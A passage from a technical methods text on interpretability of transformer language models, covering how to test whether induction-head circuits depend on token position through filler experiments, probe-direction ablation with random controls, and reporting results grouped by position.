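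| Weight falls to 96, 89 and 52 per cent, and the score's lead stays at 7 | Dilution, so the circuit varies in strength |
| The score's lead changes with neutral filler | The queries or keys contain position |
| Weight changes but the answer doesn't | Later layers tolerate or correct the difference |
| Nothing changes | No sign of dependence between 10 and 1,000 tokens on this input |

If the two neutral fillers give different results, content is still involved, and the researcher needs more kinds of filler before blaming the mask.

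The second row has two possible explanations, which another version of the test can distinguish. The researcher places the filler first, then the start token, immediately followed by the test segment. Adding filler still lengthens the prefix, but the segment's distance from the start token stays the same. The results of Ruscio and colleagues suggest that the sink would move with the token, although they tested this only over eight positions.

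### From a probe to a test of use

Suppose a probe reads position accurately from the vectors that enter the induction head. The head might still ignore it. To find out, a researcher can take the direction $w$ that the probe uses, scaled to length 1, and remove it from each vector $h$:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot w)\,w.$$

The next step is to rerun the worked design with $w$ removed. If the gap between 10 and 1,000 filler tokens shrinks, and removing a random direction doesn't shrink it, the circuit uses information along $w$. If the head gets worse equally at every length, $w$ probably carried something else the head uses.

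*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shows why the second measurement is necessary. It examined a language model at the point in training when it preferred the wrong name in a sentence. A direction in the residual stream encoded whether a name had appeared before, and seemed a likely cause of the mistake. But removing more and more of that direction made the mistake worse. The right name's score minus the wrong name's fell from −0.753 to −1.072.

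Ruscio and colleagues removed from Llama-3.2-1B the direction that best predicted position, and leakage fell by only 3 per cent. Switching off the 52 heads that attended most to the sink lowered leakage by 8 per cent, but switching off 52 random heads lowered it by 17 per cent. Without the random heads as a control, the 8 per cent drop might have looked like evidence that the sink heads were responsible.

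A small effect doesn't prove that the circuit ignores position. The network may store position along several directions, so the researcher should train a new probe after each removal until probes can no longer recover position. Even then, attention dilution would remain, because it arises in the softmax denominator rather than along any direction in the vectors.

### Reporting results by position

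Averaging over positions can hide a circuit's dependence on position, as the usual measure of an induction head shows. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a model the same 1,000 tokens twice and averages the head's attention to the correct token over the second copy. If the head's score for the correct token is always 7 higher than its score for every other token, its attention to the correct token falls from 52 per cent at the start of the second copy to 35 per cent at the end, but the average is about 43 per cent. Reporting the start and end separately would show this fall without extra computation.

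In Llama-3.2-3B, leakage was 0.296 for the first five tokens and 0.003 from token 201 onwards. Removing the mask lowered overall leakage by about two thirds but raised it slightly at tokens 6 to 12, from 0.080 to 0.090.

For text, grouping positions by powers of ten makes sense because the signal from causal averaging changes quickly over the first positions and slowly after that. For images, results could be grouped by distance from the nearest border. Each group needs its own margin of error, since the first ten positions provide far fewer measurements than the next thousand.
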